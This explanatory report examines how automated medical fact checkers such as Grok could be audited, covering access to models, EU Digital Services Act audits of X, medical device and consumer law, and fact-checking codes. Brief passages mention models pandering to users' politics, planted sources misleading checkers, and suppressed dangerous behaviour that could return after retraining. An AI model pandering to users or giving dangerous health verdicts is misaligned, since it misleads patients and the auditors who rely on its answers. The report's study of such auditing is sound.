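| What would change the verdict | A newer review that found no difference, or a claim about starting vitamin C after symptoms begin |
| Rewordings | Ten versions of the claim, with the verdict on each |

An auditor could check each of these entries without access to the model. The search entry matters because a verdict can follow from the evidence the checker found and still be wrong if the checker missed a better study. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that a checker could promise to consider every relevant document in a named collection up to a given date, but they don't think anyone could promise this for the whole web. They also note that planted sources can mislead checkers, so an auditor still has to judge whether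 the named evidence deserves trust.

A warrant that a language model writes after the verdict could be as unreliable as any other justification, so the software has to record the search as it happens and test the rewordings by running them. Some research systems go further and calculate the verdict from a displayed proof, which makes the proof the real reason for the verdict. One such system for financial claims accepted none of 600 false test claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. But the software first has to translate the claim into formal logic, and a wrong translation produces a valid proof of the wrong statement, which may be more persuasive than an ordinary mistake.

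Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works to see how far formal methods have been applied to fact checking. These methods produce proofs or other records that a second program can check. Of the 121 works, 38 concerned the system that does the checking, and only four of those applied a formal method directly to fact checking or a related problem, such as tracing where a photograph came from. Another 21 described methods built for other fields, and 13 were background, such as standards and surveys. By comparison, 22 works applied formal methods directly to claims or to the reasoning from evidence to verdict. Kekatos and colleagues found no framework that combined guarantees about individual parts of the process behind a published verdict into a guarantee about the whole process.

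Borrowing methods from other fields will not be simple. Existing ones can prove that a small change, such as replacing a word with a synonym, will not alter a program's output, but they can't yet handle a real statistic attached to the wrong group of people, which is a common way for medical claims to mislead.

The review supports the conclusion that builders of fact checkers have hardly used these methods, but the exact counts are less certain. Kekatos and colleagues followed citations from an initial set of papers and did not screen every search result, so they may have missed work that uses other terms. More than half of the 38 works on checking systems date from 2024 or later, so the count could soon be out of date. The review also leaves out purely statistical methods, which let an auditor estimate a checker's error rate from a sample without proving anything about its software.

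### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, for five reasons. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they must guess which ones matter. They can't examine the parts of a system separately. Their results depend on the questions they choose, and a developer who knows the questions can fix those answers and leave the underlying fault. Explanations obtained from outside are unreliable. Finally, an outside test does little to help repair the faults it finds.

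Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She uses all the historical records she can get of how a system treated real people, so she doesn't guess at inputs. She thinks an auditor should decide whether something is going wrong and leave the engineers to find the cause. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find them.

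The two sides disagree less than it seems, because O'Neil relies on records of other people's use, which black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it doesn't include. She gets these records from the companies, or from regulators who require them. Outsiders who study chatbots have no such records, so her defence of black-box auditing assumes access that they lack. On her argument, though, these records may be more useful to an auditor than the model's inner workings.

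For a medical checker, that seems mostly right.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Is the checker wrong about these particular claims? | The public product |
| How often is it wrong in real use? | A random sample of logged questions and verdicts |
| What did it tell this patient? | The log of that conversation |
| Did the search or the model's judgement cause an error? | Logs of the pages retrieved, and a way to rerun the claim with different evidence |
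| Did an update make it worse? | A list of changes and access to the old version |
| Did the company already know about a fault? | Internal test results and documents |
| Could some rare wording produce a dangerous verdict that no sample contains? | Preferably the model's inner workings |

Only the last question calls for access to the model itself. To be 95% confident that a checker makes lethal errors in fewer than one in 10,000 high-severity verdicts, an auditor would need to review about 30,000 of them and find no lethal errors. If three clinicians each spent 20 minutes on every verdict, the review would take them 30,000 hours in total. An auditor with access to the model's internal calculations can use software to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is often much faster than trying inputs at random. Auditors could also retrain a copy of the model to see whether dangerous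 behaviour that the company had suppressed comes back.

Casper and colleagues give another example that would suit a medical checker. To test whether a model panders to its users' politics, an outsider can only try examples. An auditor with internal access could check whether the model's internal state represents a user's politics at all. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander than any number of examples. The same test could show whether a checker represents a user's wish for a remedy to work.

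These benefits are still largely unproven in medicine. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are imperfect, and that searches guided by internal calculations are harder for text than for images. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that intervened in a model's internal representations to test what caused its answers. An auditor who can get only one kind of access should therefore probably ask for the logs.

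### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

The strongest reason to withhold logs is privacy. People tell chatbots about symptoms, diagnoses and family problems, and removing names may not hide the identity of someone who mentions a rare disease and a small town. DeVerna and colleagues accept that transparency would expose more sensitive data, and say that any rule must specify who can see which data and how the data will be protected. An auditor could work on the company's own computers and take away only totals, while clinicians see only the claim and verdict, not the rest of the conversation. The auditor would still have to choose the sample, because a company that chose it could leave out the worst answers.

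Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues note that Google argued against sharing source code in 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act. Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. A company that takes this position should at least let outsiders run such tests, but terms of service that ban automated use hinder them.

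Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors deeper access without letting them copy a model. Auditors could send their tests to the company's servers and receive only the results, perhaps after developing the tests on a mock version of the model. They could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Designing secure remote access is still an unsolved problem, because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model.

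Other industries have secrets but still admit auditors. Davis and colleagues point to a programme for auditing medical device makers in which regulators get full access to the systems under audit. They also reviewed 58 works on auditing whole AI systems and found that nearly three-quarters used an internal approach, which they attribute partly to outsiders' lack of access.

Finally, a company may fear that people will game its checker. If it published exactly how its software ranks medical sources, a supplement seller could design a website to rank highly. This is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but not from an auditor who has agreed not to publish them. Companies can game audits too, which is why the auditor has to keep some test claims secret.

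## Does any law require a fact checker to be audited?

No EU or US law appears to mention automated fact checkers, or to require anyone to measure how often their verdicts are wrong. The closest is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines the platform as a whole, and so covers Grok's replies and Community Notes only as features of X. Other laws apply to a checker mainly when its maker presents it as a medical tool or makes promises about its accuracy.

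### What the largest platforms must do

The Act's strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and very large online search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. X has been classed as a very large online platform since April 2023. An app that checked health claims for two million people would have none of the duties in the table.

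| Article | What the company must do | What this could mean for a medical checker |
|---|---|---|
| 34, risk assessment | Analyse the systemic risks of its service every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them | X considers whether Grok's health verdicts endanger the public |
| 35, mitigation | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | X limits Grok's health answers to vetted sources |
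| 37, audit | Pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance with the Act and with any codes it has signed | An auditor examines whether X met the first two duties |
| 40, data access | Give data to regulators and to researchers who qualify | Researchers collect Grok's public replies |
| 42, publication | Publish the risk assessment, the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit | Outsiders read how X assessed Grok |

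The Act's definition of systemic risk covers health. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a law professor's summary, quotes a list of these risks that includes negative effects on "the protection of public health" and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. This matters because most false medical claims, such as that vitamin C cures flu, are legal, so a law that dealt only with illegal content would miss them.

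A single reply endorsing sodium bromide as table salt would probably not breach the Act, because one bad answer is not a systemic risk and the Act sets no maximum error rate. X could comply by seriously investigating how often Grok gives dangerous health advice and taking proportionate steps to reduce it. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

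EU law requires companies to publish error rates and other indicators of accuracy for the automated tools they use in content moderation, broken down by official EU language. Content moderation here means dealing with posts that are illegal or break the platform's own terms, so a bot that answers users' questions presumably doesn't count. If lawmakers extended this duty to automated verdicts, auditors would at least have a published figure to test.

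The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. It isn't clear that OpenAI's risk assessment has to include answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web, such as a reply to someone asking whether it is safe to stop a blood thinner. If the first audit covers 2027 and OpenAI takes the full three months to publish it, the public may not see it until spring 2028.

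### Who chooses the auditor, and what a negative opinion means

A platform chooses its auditor and pays the fee. To limit the conflict of interest, the Act excludes any firm that has sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. It also limits an auditor to ten consecutive years and forbids fees that depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all relevant data and premises, far more than outside researchers have.

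For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it won't.

Almost every platform gets a negative overall opinion, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in *Compact*, a magazine from KPMG, which carries out some of these audits. In 2024, 18 of 19 platforms received one, with Wikipedia the only exception. In 2025, 19 of the 21 platforms that had published their reports did. But only 11% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative in 2024, and 6% in 2025.

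The overall opinion is so often negative because platforms have many obligations and failing any one of them makes it negative. A platform with 75 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each would avoid a negative opinion only about 1% of the time (0.94⁷⁵). In practice failures cluster on some platforms, so a few do better than this. The overall opinion therefore reveals very little, and readers need the conclusions on individual articles.

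### How X's two auditors differed

Albert compared all 19 audits from 2024 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that only X received negative conclusions on assessing and mitigating systemic risks. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendation software, moderation, advertising and use of data. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data risks but never provided it.

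FTI also objected to X's assessment of its policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach. X had treated the policy only as a safeguard, although it could also create risks. The same objection could apply to a fact checker. A company will naturally list its fact checker among its measures against misinformation, but a checker that is sometimes wrong also spreads misinformation, and a good risk assessment would consider both effects.

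X refused to follow FTI's recommendations. It cited uncertainty about what the articles require and the Commission's investigation of X, which had been open since December 2023. For 2025 it hired another firm, BDO.

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The overall opinion was again negative, this time because BDO did not test ten of the 75 requirements. It left them out because the Commission was investigating them, and said its opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Of the other requirements, 51 received a positive conclusion, some with comments. Nothing happened during the period to trigger the remaining 14, so BDO checked only that X had suitable procedures for them.

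Those ten include the duties that matter most for a medical checker, which are to assess systemic risks, mitigate them and give researchers access to public data. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of audit firms that advises its members, in many cases, not to judge compliance with obligations that are under investigation. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks the firms also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and cites Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that declining to judge has a legal basis.

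The group's argument is weak when applied to a fact checker, because an auditor can sample Grok's replies and count the errors whatever evidence the Commission holds. The practice also removes independent scrutiny where regulators already suspect a problem, and an investigation can last for years.

BDO's published report does not mention Community Notes, Grok or health. The public version omits the names of many documents that BDO inspected, and some of those may concern these subjects. BDO recorded no notable changes to the audited systems, although X had added Grok to its public threads in March 2025. BDO may not have considered Grok part of the audit.

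BDO's tests could not have revealed a wrong verdict. Its staff asked X's employees how processes worked, watched some of those processes and inspected documents. X supplied or developed many of the benchmarks. For example, platforms must enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", which BDO's report defines as following X's own policies. BDO says part of its work was to verify the accuracy and completeness of X's transparency reports, but the steps it lists for the figures on moderation software confirm only that X published them for each language.

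BDO's team consisted of accountants and information systems auditors, some with experience in data science, and it consulted no outside experts. Without clinicians, it could not have judged Grok's medical verdicts. The Act did not clearly require it to judge them, because the auditor's job is to decide whether X met its legal duties.

Albert found the same emphasis on paperwork in most of the 2024 audits. Auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks, but rarely whether its assessment was any good. He attributes this partly to the Act, which gives no settled benchmarks for these duties. Auditors can go further. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub argued that checking every user's age would drive people to less safe sites. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this reasoning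 and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

An auditor could challenge a claim about health answers in the same way. If X wrote that Grok reduces medical misinformation, the auditor could ask for the error rates behind that statement. X would then have to produce a study, commission one or accept a negative conclusion.

### What the Disinformation Code covers

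The yearly audit also covers any official codes of conduct that a platform has signed. The most relevant to fact checking is the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which began as a voluntary code in 2018 and became part of the Digital Services Act framework in July 2025. Its signatories can commit to working with fact-checking organisations, using their findings across their services and giving them data. These commitments concern human fact-checkers, so an auditor would examine whether a platform had worked with them as promised, not whether the platform's own software gives correct verdicts.

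Companies can also choose which commitments to accept. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would withdraw from all the fact-checking commitments in the Disinformation Code before the code became official, arguing that they were not appropriate or effective for Search and YouTube. X, the platform with the most visible automated fact checkers, left the code in 2023, so it has no commitments under it to audit. BDO confirms that the only code that applied to X during its audit was the one on illegal hate speech.

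Even companies that signed did not always keep their commitments. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which represents fact-checking organisations, concluded in a January 2024 review that most large platforms were falling short on fact-checking. The network's members have an interest in the outcome, since platforms pay some of them for their work. But the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, also found large gaps between what platforms promised and what they did in the first half of 2024.

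Both reviews predate compulsory audits of the code. Compact expects the 2025–26 audits to be the first to cover the code, and to do so for every very large platform and search engine that has signed it. The audit reports began to appear in late 2026, but Scott and Jahangir noted on 1 December that some were still missing. Even a complete set will leave out any commitment that a company dropped, so Google could get a perfect result under the code without working with any fact-checkers.

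### The investigation of Grok

The European Commission has more power than any auditor, and it is already investigating Grok. It opened a case on 26 January 2026 to examine whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of introducing Grok's features in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The announcement focuses on sexually explicit images, some of which may amount to child sexual abuse material, that users made from photographs of real people. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before introducing features that could have a critical impact.

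This last duty, to assess a feature before launch, may matter most for fact checking. X turned Grok into a public fact checker within weeks, and by the time of a yearly assessment it had already answered a very large number of questions. An assessment before launch could have dealt with health answers. Companies cannot safely skip this step, as TikTok found when it withdrew a rewards programme from the EU. However, Albert found that at least three auditors in 2024 only recommended clearer policies on when to carry out such an assessment, without deciding whether a particular feature should have had one.

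Fact checks are not part of the announced scope of the Grok case, but some of the risks named in it could include them. The Commission is considering serious harm to physical and mental well-being from Grok's features, and SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026)

 notes that X also uses Grok to give users context on posts. The Commission has asked about Grok's written answers before. IT-Online reports that it sent X questions in September 2025 that covered antisemitic text Grok had posted that summer.

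The case was still open in early December 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have announced preliminary findings. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what regulators could achieve with more contested kinds of harmful content if they can't enforce the Act over child abuse images. Medical verdicts are certainly more contested than those images. Scott and Jahangir report that in its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI features make intimate fake images cheaper to produce, but mostly described this as a problem with content made elsewhere.

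A case against Meta shows that the European Commission is willing to judge the quality of a risk assessment. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the likelihood and severity of harm from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 3 December 2026). Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through four annual reports. Meta can still contest the findings. If they stand, the Commission could reasonably expect a platform whose bot answers medical questions to properly assess the risk of harm from its answers, including by estimating how often they are dangerous.

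### What the fine on X changed for researchers

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The decision concerned X's misleading verification badges, its advertising records and its treatment of researchers. According to eucrim, X had failed to give researchers effective access to public data. That failure is the part of the decision that matters for auditing Grok, because Grok's replies are public but hard to collect in large numbers without X's cooperation.

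X has since promised to process researchers' applications faster, provide the data free of charge and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public posts, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). If X keeps these promises, a university team studying risks to public health in the EU could collect thousands of Grok's health verdicts and have clinicians grade a random sample.

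X has six months from July 2026 to carry out the plan, after which an external auditor will examine the changes. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the audit arrangements inadequate and the whole plan therefore insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must consider.

Researchers would have to request data that the company doesn't publish to find out who saw a verdict or to study private conversations. In July 2025, the Commission adopted rules on how qualified researchers can apply for such data through national regulators. BDO found no such requests to X during its audit period, which ended just before the rules were adopted. The rules will also apply to ChatGPT's search function. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

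### When a checker becomes a medical device

Most medical checkers are too small to fall under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules. If a start-up makes an app that gives a verdict on any health claim a user types in, the app's intended purpose largely determines whether anyone outside the company has to examine it before release.

Under EU law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease in people. The intended purpose is the use the manufacturer describes in its labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. An app that checks a general claim such as "Suddenly stopping a blood thinner can lead to a stroke" works much like a reference book and would probably not be a device. If the company adds a feature that asks for the user's diagnosis and prescriptions, then advertises it as a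 way to decide whether to stop a drug, it has probably made a medical device. A "not medical advice" disclaimer is unlikely to change that if the advertising contradicts it.

The level of scrutiny depends on how serious the harm could be. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four main classes. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An app that tells people whether to stop a blood thinner could well be in class III. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's quality system and technical evidence before the product goes on sale.

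This classification also determines how the EU's AI Act applies. AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside assessment. Its maker must then declare how accurate it is, design it to keep logs automatically, allow for human oversight and monitor it after release. The logs could record the searches and verdicts that outside auditors usually can't see. But the EU has postponed these duties for AI in regulated products until August 2028. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, for which the date is now December 2027, but fact checking is not on it.

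The general version of the app would therefore have much lighter duties under the AI Act. The company would have to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It is unclear whether the votes of Community Notes raters would count as such a review. Neither rule requires the text to be true.

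Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test them for systemic risks. The accompanying code of practice concentrates on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could therefore follow it without measuring how often its model gets medical claims wrong.

American device law also depends on intended use. A product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intention from advertising, design and other circumstances. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps doctors make decisions, but the exemption doesn't extend to software for patients. General reference material usually doesn't count as a device.

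| | Judges health claims in general | Judges whether a claim applies to this patient's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical device | Probably not | Probably |
| High-risk under the AI Act | Probably not | Yes, if it needs a notified body |
| US medical device | Probably not | Probably |
| Outside examination before release | None | A notified body in the EU, and often the FDA in the US |

These answers are interpretations, because neither regulator seems to have published a decision on a fact checker. They also show the main weakness of relying on intended purpose, which is that a company may avoid an examination by describing its product cautiously, even if many people use the product for the purpose the company disclaims. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, yet many Americans use chatbots to work out what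 is causing their symptoms.

A reasonable argument for the distinction is that if every source of health information were a medical device, libraries and newspapers would need regulatory approval, and a charity that debunks quack cures might have to close. The argument is weaker for software that answers each user's question individually, because its answers can move from general information to personal advice within one conversation.

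### What happens if the company advertises its accuracy

In the United States, consumer protection law would still apply to the general version of the app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it expects companies to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for health claims. It doesn't approve products in advance, so a company can release a checker without testing it, but the company takes a legal risk if it advertises accuracy that it can't support.

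The FTC applied this to a similar product in 2025, when it took action against Workado, which had advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the software only 53% accurate on general text, and that its model was suited only to academic writing. Under the settlement, Workado may not make such claims without reliable evidence.

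A company selling a medical checker could easily get into the same kind of trouble by advertising the checker's score on a fact-checking archive, where nearly all the claims are false. The score could be genuine and still mislead buyers, because the checker's "false" verdicts would be less reliable on the more even mix of claims that people ask about.

State law can also apply to such claims. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculated any such figures. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 300,000 verdicts with no errors to confirm a rate that low, so any company that advertises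 such a rate should have a very large study to support it.

Consumer law is much less useful against a company that promises nothing. The FTC could argue that releasing a dangerous checker is unfair even without a false advertisement, but it would have to show substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits did not outweigh. Private chatbot conversations leave little outside evidence of such injury. If the FTC won or settled a case, it could require regular independent assessments, as it has in several privacy cases. A court-backed audit of a medical checker is therefore possible, but it would probably come only after people had been hurt.

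### What general audit standards would add

Companies can also adopt standards voluntarily, and regulators or customers can ask them to. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is free and applies to any kind of AI. It divides risk management into four functions. For a medical checker, a company would assign responsibility for wrong verdicts (govern), work out who uses the checker and what could happen to them (map), estimate its error rates (measure) and decide what to fix first (manage).

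The NIST framework would improve on the audits of X in at least two ways. It calls for regular assessments by people who did not build the system, and for a record of how far test results apply beyond the test conditions. A company that had tested its checker only on clear statements about drugs would have to acknowledge that the checker might do worse on vague Reddit posts. But NIST sets no pass mark, and nobody certifies that a company has followed the framework.

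ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, does allow certification. An outside body examines whether a company has a proper system for managing its AI, with defined responsibilities, impact assessments, internal audits and a procedure for correcting problems. The certificate covers the management system, not the product's accuracy, so a hospital choosing between two certified companies would still need their checkers' error rates. Both companies could be certified even if one checker missed 5% of false medical claims and the other missed 40%, provided that both companies measured their errors and followed their own procedures for dealing with them.

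*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an internal audit method that deals more directly with the product. The team, mostly researchers at Google, drew on aerospace, medical devices and finance. In five stages, auditors define the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system and reflect on whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The company does this before release, while it can still decide not to launch.

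One of the method's tools, failure modes and effects analysis, suits medical claims well. The team lists the ways the system could fail, then ranks them by likelihood and severity. For a checker, the list might include answering a question about food as if it were about chemistry, relying on a withdrawn study, or treating a lack of evidence as proof that a claim is false. Listing the first failure could have led someone to consider the danger of sodium bromide before a patient ate it.

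Like any internal audit, the method lacks independence, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors may share the organisation's biases. But the documents these auditors collect could help an outsider. If a company had to keep its list of failures, its test results and its reasons for launching, an auditor under the Digital Services Act could compare them with what the checker later did in public, and ask why the company had accepted a risk it knew about.

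## How are wrong verdicts reported, corrected and answered for?

If an audit finds that a checker gives dangerous verdicts, someone has to correct them, warn the people who read them and take responsibility for any harm. Human fact-checkers have codes of practice for this, and outsiders assess whether they comply. Automated checkers have no equivalent, so people who want a wrong verdict corrected depend on journalists, general complaint procedures and the courts.

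### What human fact-checkers sign up to

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, runs the main worldwide code for fact checkers. The code has about 180 signatories, judging by a survey by IFCN (2026) in which the 141 organisations that answered made up 77.5% of the total. Signatories promise to judge all sides by the same standard, give their sources, disclose who funds and runs them, publish their methods, and correct mistakes openly. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* divides these five commitments into 31 criteria. An independent assessor checks each applicant against the criteria, and an advisory board reviews the assessment.

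In one assessment published by IFCN (2023), the assessor read a dozen of the Associated Press's fact checks, looking at sources, method and partisanship, before marking the agency compliant. A dozen fact checks are enough to see how an organisation works, but too few to measure how often it is wrong. Even if all 12 verdicts were right, the true error rate could be as high as 22%.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) has a similar code, the *Code of Standards*, with some stricter rules. Two outside assessors review each applicant without knowing each other's identity, and membership expires after two years. Someone other than the author must edit every fact check before publication. If a mistake changes the conclusion, the member must explain how it happened.

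Readers who are dissatisfied with a member's response can complain to the network, which can impose penalties from a private reprimand to expulsion for three to five years. Expulsion could be expensive, because European organisations need membership to join Meta's fact-checking programme, according to EFCSN (2025). But the network won't examine a complaint about a single article unless it involves a significant breach of the code. Its main job is to ensure that members follow a sound process, not to decide whether each verdict is right.

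Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026), in *Beyond compliance*, examined how well the correction rules work in practice by checking the websites of all 62 EFCSN members. They found that 61 had a corrections policy. Between January 2024 and mid-October 2025, 42 members published a total of 490 corrections, while 19 (30.6%) published none. The study can't show whether an organisation with no corrections made few mistakes or failed to admit them.

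The researchers read 299 of the corrections, chosen at random. Most were minor, but 18.7% changed the verdict or the method behind it. About two-thirds left out who was responsible for the error, and 37.5% left out its cause. Members made 36.8% of the corrections within 24 hours. They made 26.1% after a week or more, which could be too late for a reader deciding whether to take a drug.

If the sample is typical, the 62 organisations together published about 92 substantial corrections in 21 months. The hypothetical reply bot in the earlier sampling example gave about 7,800 wrong health verdicts in one month, more than any newsroom procedure could correct by hand.

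### Could a machine checker meet the code?

X, Google and OpenAI couldn't sign the IFCN code, because it is open only to organisations set up for fact-checking. Its commitments are still useful for identifying what their products lack. The table is an interpretation, because neither network has published an assessment of an automated fact checker.

| IFCN commitment | Possible now | Possible with changes | Needs a named person |
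|---|---|---|---|
| Non-partisanship and fairness | Give the software the same instructions for every claim | Test whether verdicts change with the speaker's party | Answer for the company's political ties |
| Sources | Link to the pages used | Use primary sources and more than one, and keep copies of the pages | Approve any exception |
| Funding and organisation | Publish the company's owners and income | Publish who can change the checker's instructions | Take editorial control, with a published biography |
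| Methodology | Invite users to submit claims | Set out the evidence on both sides and publish how the checker weighs it | Approve the method |
| Corrections | Publish a policy | Send the correction to everyone who received the wrong verdict | Decide disputed complaints |

A machine checker could do better than a newsroom at one part of the corrections commitment, which is telling people who saw a mistake that it has been corrected. A newspaper rarely knows who read a mistaken article, but a chatbot company usually knows which accounts received an answer. The company would still need a way to decide when new evidence should overturn an old verdict, and Kekatos and colleagues found no formal method for this.

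The European rule on editing is harder to meet. Grok typically answers in about a minute, so no editor can read each reply before it is posted. A company could instead have clinicians pre-approve answers to the most common high-severity questions, such as whether it is safe to stop a blood thinner, and have the bot use those answers. Answers to unusual questions would remain unedited.

The last column reflects the need for accountability. Someone with authority over the checker has to be available to explain a decision, hear objections and face the consequences if the decision was careless. A chatbot can't fill this role because, although it can generate an apology, it can't lose a licence or pay compensation. This doesn't assume that people are more accurate than machines.

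### What the networks say about AI

The IFCN code did not mention AI in February 2026, and neither did the European code in October 2024. The IFCN planned a full review for 2025 and 2026 that would cover generative AI, according to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*, but it doesn't appear to have published a revised code. The network also reported that an assessment takes about six months and that signatories with five successful renewals are now assessed every two years. That would be too slow for a checker whose model changes every few weeks.

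*Fact-checking leaders discuss opportunities and pitfalls of AI* (Nyariki, 2025) reported that in September 2025 the IFCN was still asking signatories how the code should approach AI. It also described an error by Rai, the chatbot of Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines. Rai confused two people with similar names and told Gemma Mendoza, who leads the team behind it, that she was a widow. Her team improved the chatbot's name recognition and raised the confidence threshold for answering. Mendoza then kept it in a single chat room and reviewed every response, which a company with millions of users can't do.

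Individual organisations have gone further than the networks. The Croatian fact-checker Faktograf (2025) requires both the person who used an AI tool and an editor to review the result before publication. The European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking* describes a study of 18 fact-checking organisations' guidelines, which also emphasise human oversight and accountability.

These rules suit AI that helps a journalist write an article, but not a chatbot that answers the public directly. Fact-checkers now have such a chatbot, the Global Fact-Check Chatbot, which RoundCheck reports was made by 60 IFCN signatories together with the EFCSN and regional alliances. Since its makers include signatories, the revised code should specify whether each of its answers counts as a fact check and so carries the same duty of correction.

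The networks also have a commercial interest in how the public sees AI checkers. The IFCN's director said at its 2026 conference that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models (PolitiFact, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges*, 2026). If the networks certified machine checkers, they would be judging their members' competitors.

### The label on a BMJ investigation

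Getting a verdict reviewed can be hard, even with a code and assessors. In November 2021 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published allegations of poor practice at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the 153 sites in the main trial of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. The journal relied on dozens of documents from Brook Jackson, a former Ventavia employee. Eight days later Lead Stories, an American company that checked posts for Facebook, rated the article "missing context". Facebook had created this category for content that is true but could mislead.

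Lead Stories defended the rating in *Context Matters* (2022) by pointing to how readers had interpreted the article. Some posts claimed that Pfizer had committed fraud or that the whole trial was unsound, though the BMJ had written neither. But *Facebook versus the BMJ* (Coombes and Davies, 2022), the journal's own account, noted that Lead Stories had not identified any errors in the investigation. The fact check, whose web address included "hoax-alert", had also called the BMJ a "news blog".

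Facebook's software attached the warning to users' posts that linked to the article, including some from before the fact check. Many users saw "missing context", but the administrators of a private group for people with neurological problems after vaccination were told that a post was "partly false", a more serious rating. Some readers said they couldn't share the article at all. Lead Stories replied that under Facebook's rules, "missing context" leads only to a label. If both accounts are right, the verdict became harsher somewhere between the fact-checker and the reader.

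The BMJ asked Lead Stories to remove its article, and Lead Stories refused. Its editor said that Facebook controlled the wording of the warnings, so the BMJ should take any complaint about the wording to Facebook. Facebook's parent company, Meta, said that fact-checkers decide ratings independently and that publishers should appeal to them. The IFCN, which had certified Lead Stories, referred the BMJ back to Facebook. In December the journal's editors wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to the New Statesman, Lead Stories responded to the letter but Zuckerberg didn't.

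The warning was still in place on 19 January 2022. The BMJ was waiting for an answer to its formal complaint that Lead Stories had broken the IFCN's rule on non-partisanship, and it planned to appeal to Facebook's Oversight Board. After two months of appeals, nobody independent had ruled on whether the warning was justified.

An independent reviewer would have had a real dispute to settle. *Quantifying Public Engagement With Science and Malinformation on COVID-19 Vaccines* largely sides with the critics, faulting the BMJ for presenting too little evidence of data falsification and for extending one contractor's problems to the whole trial. That criticism could justify adding context, but not telling a support group that the BMJ's article was partly false.

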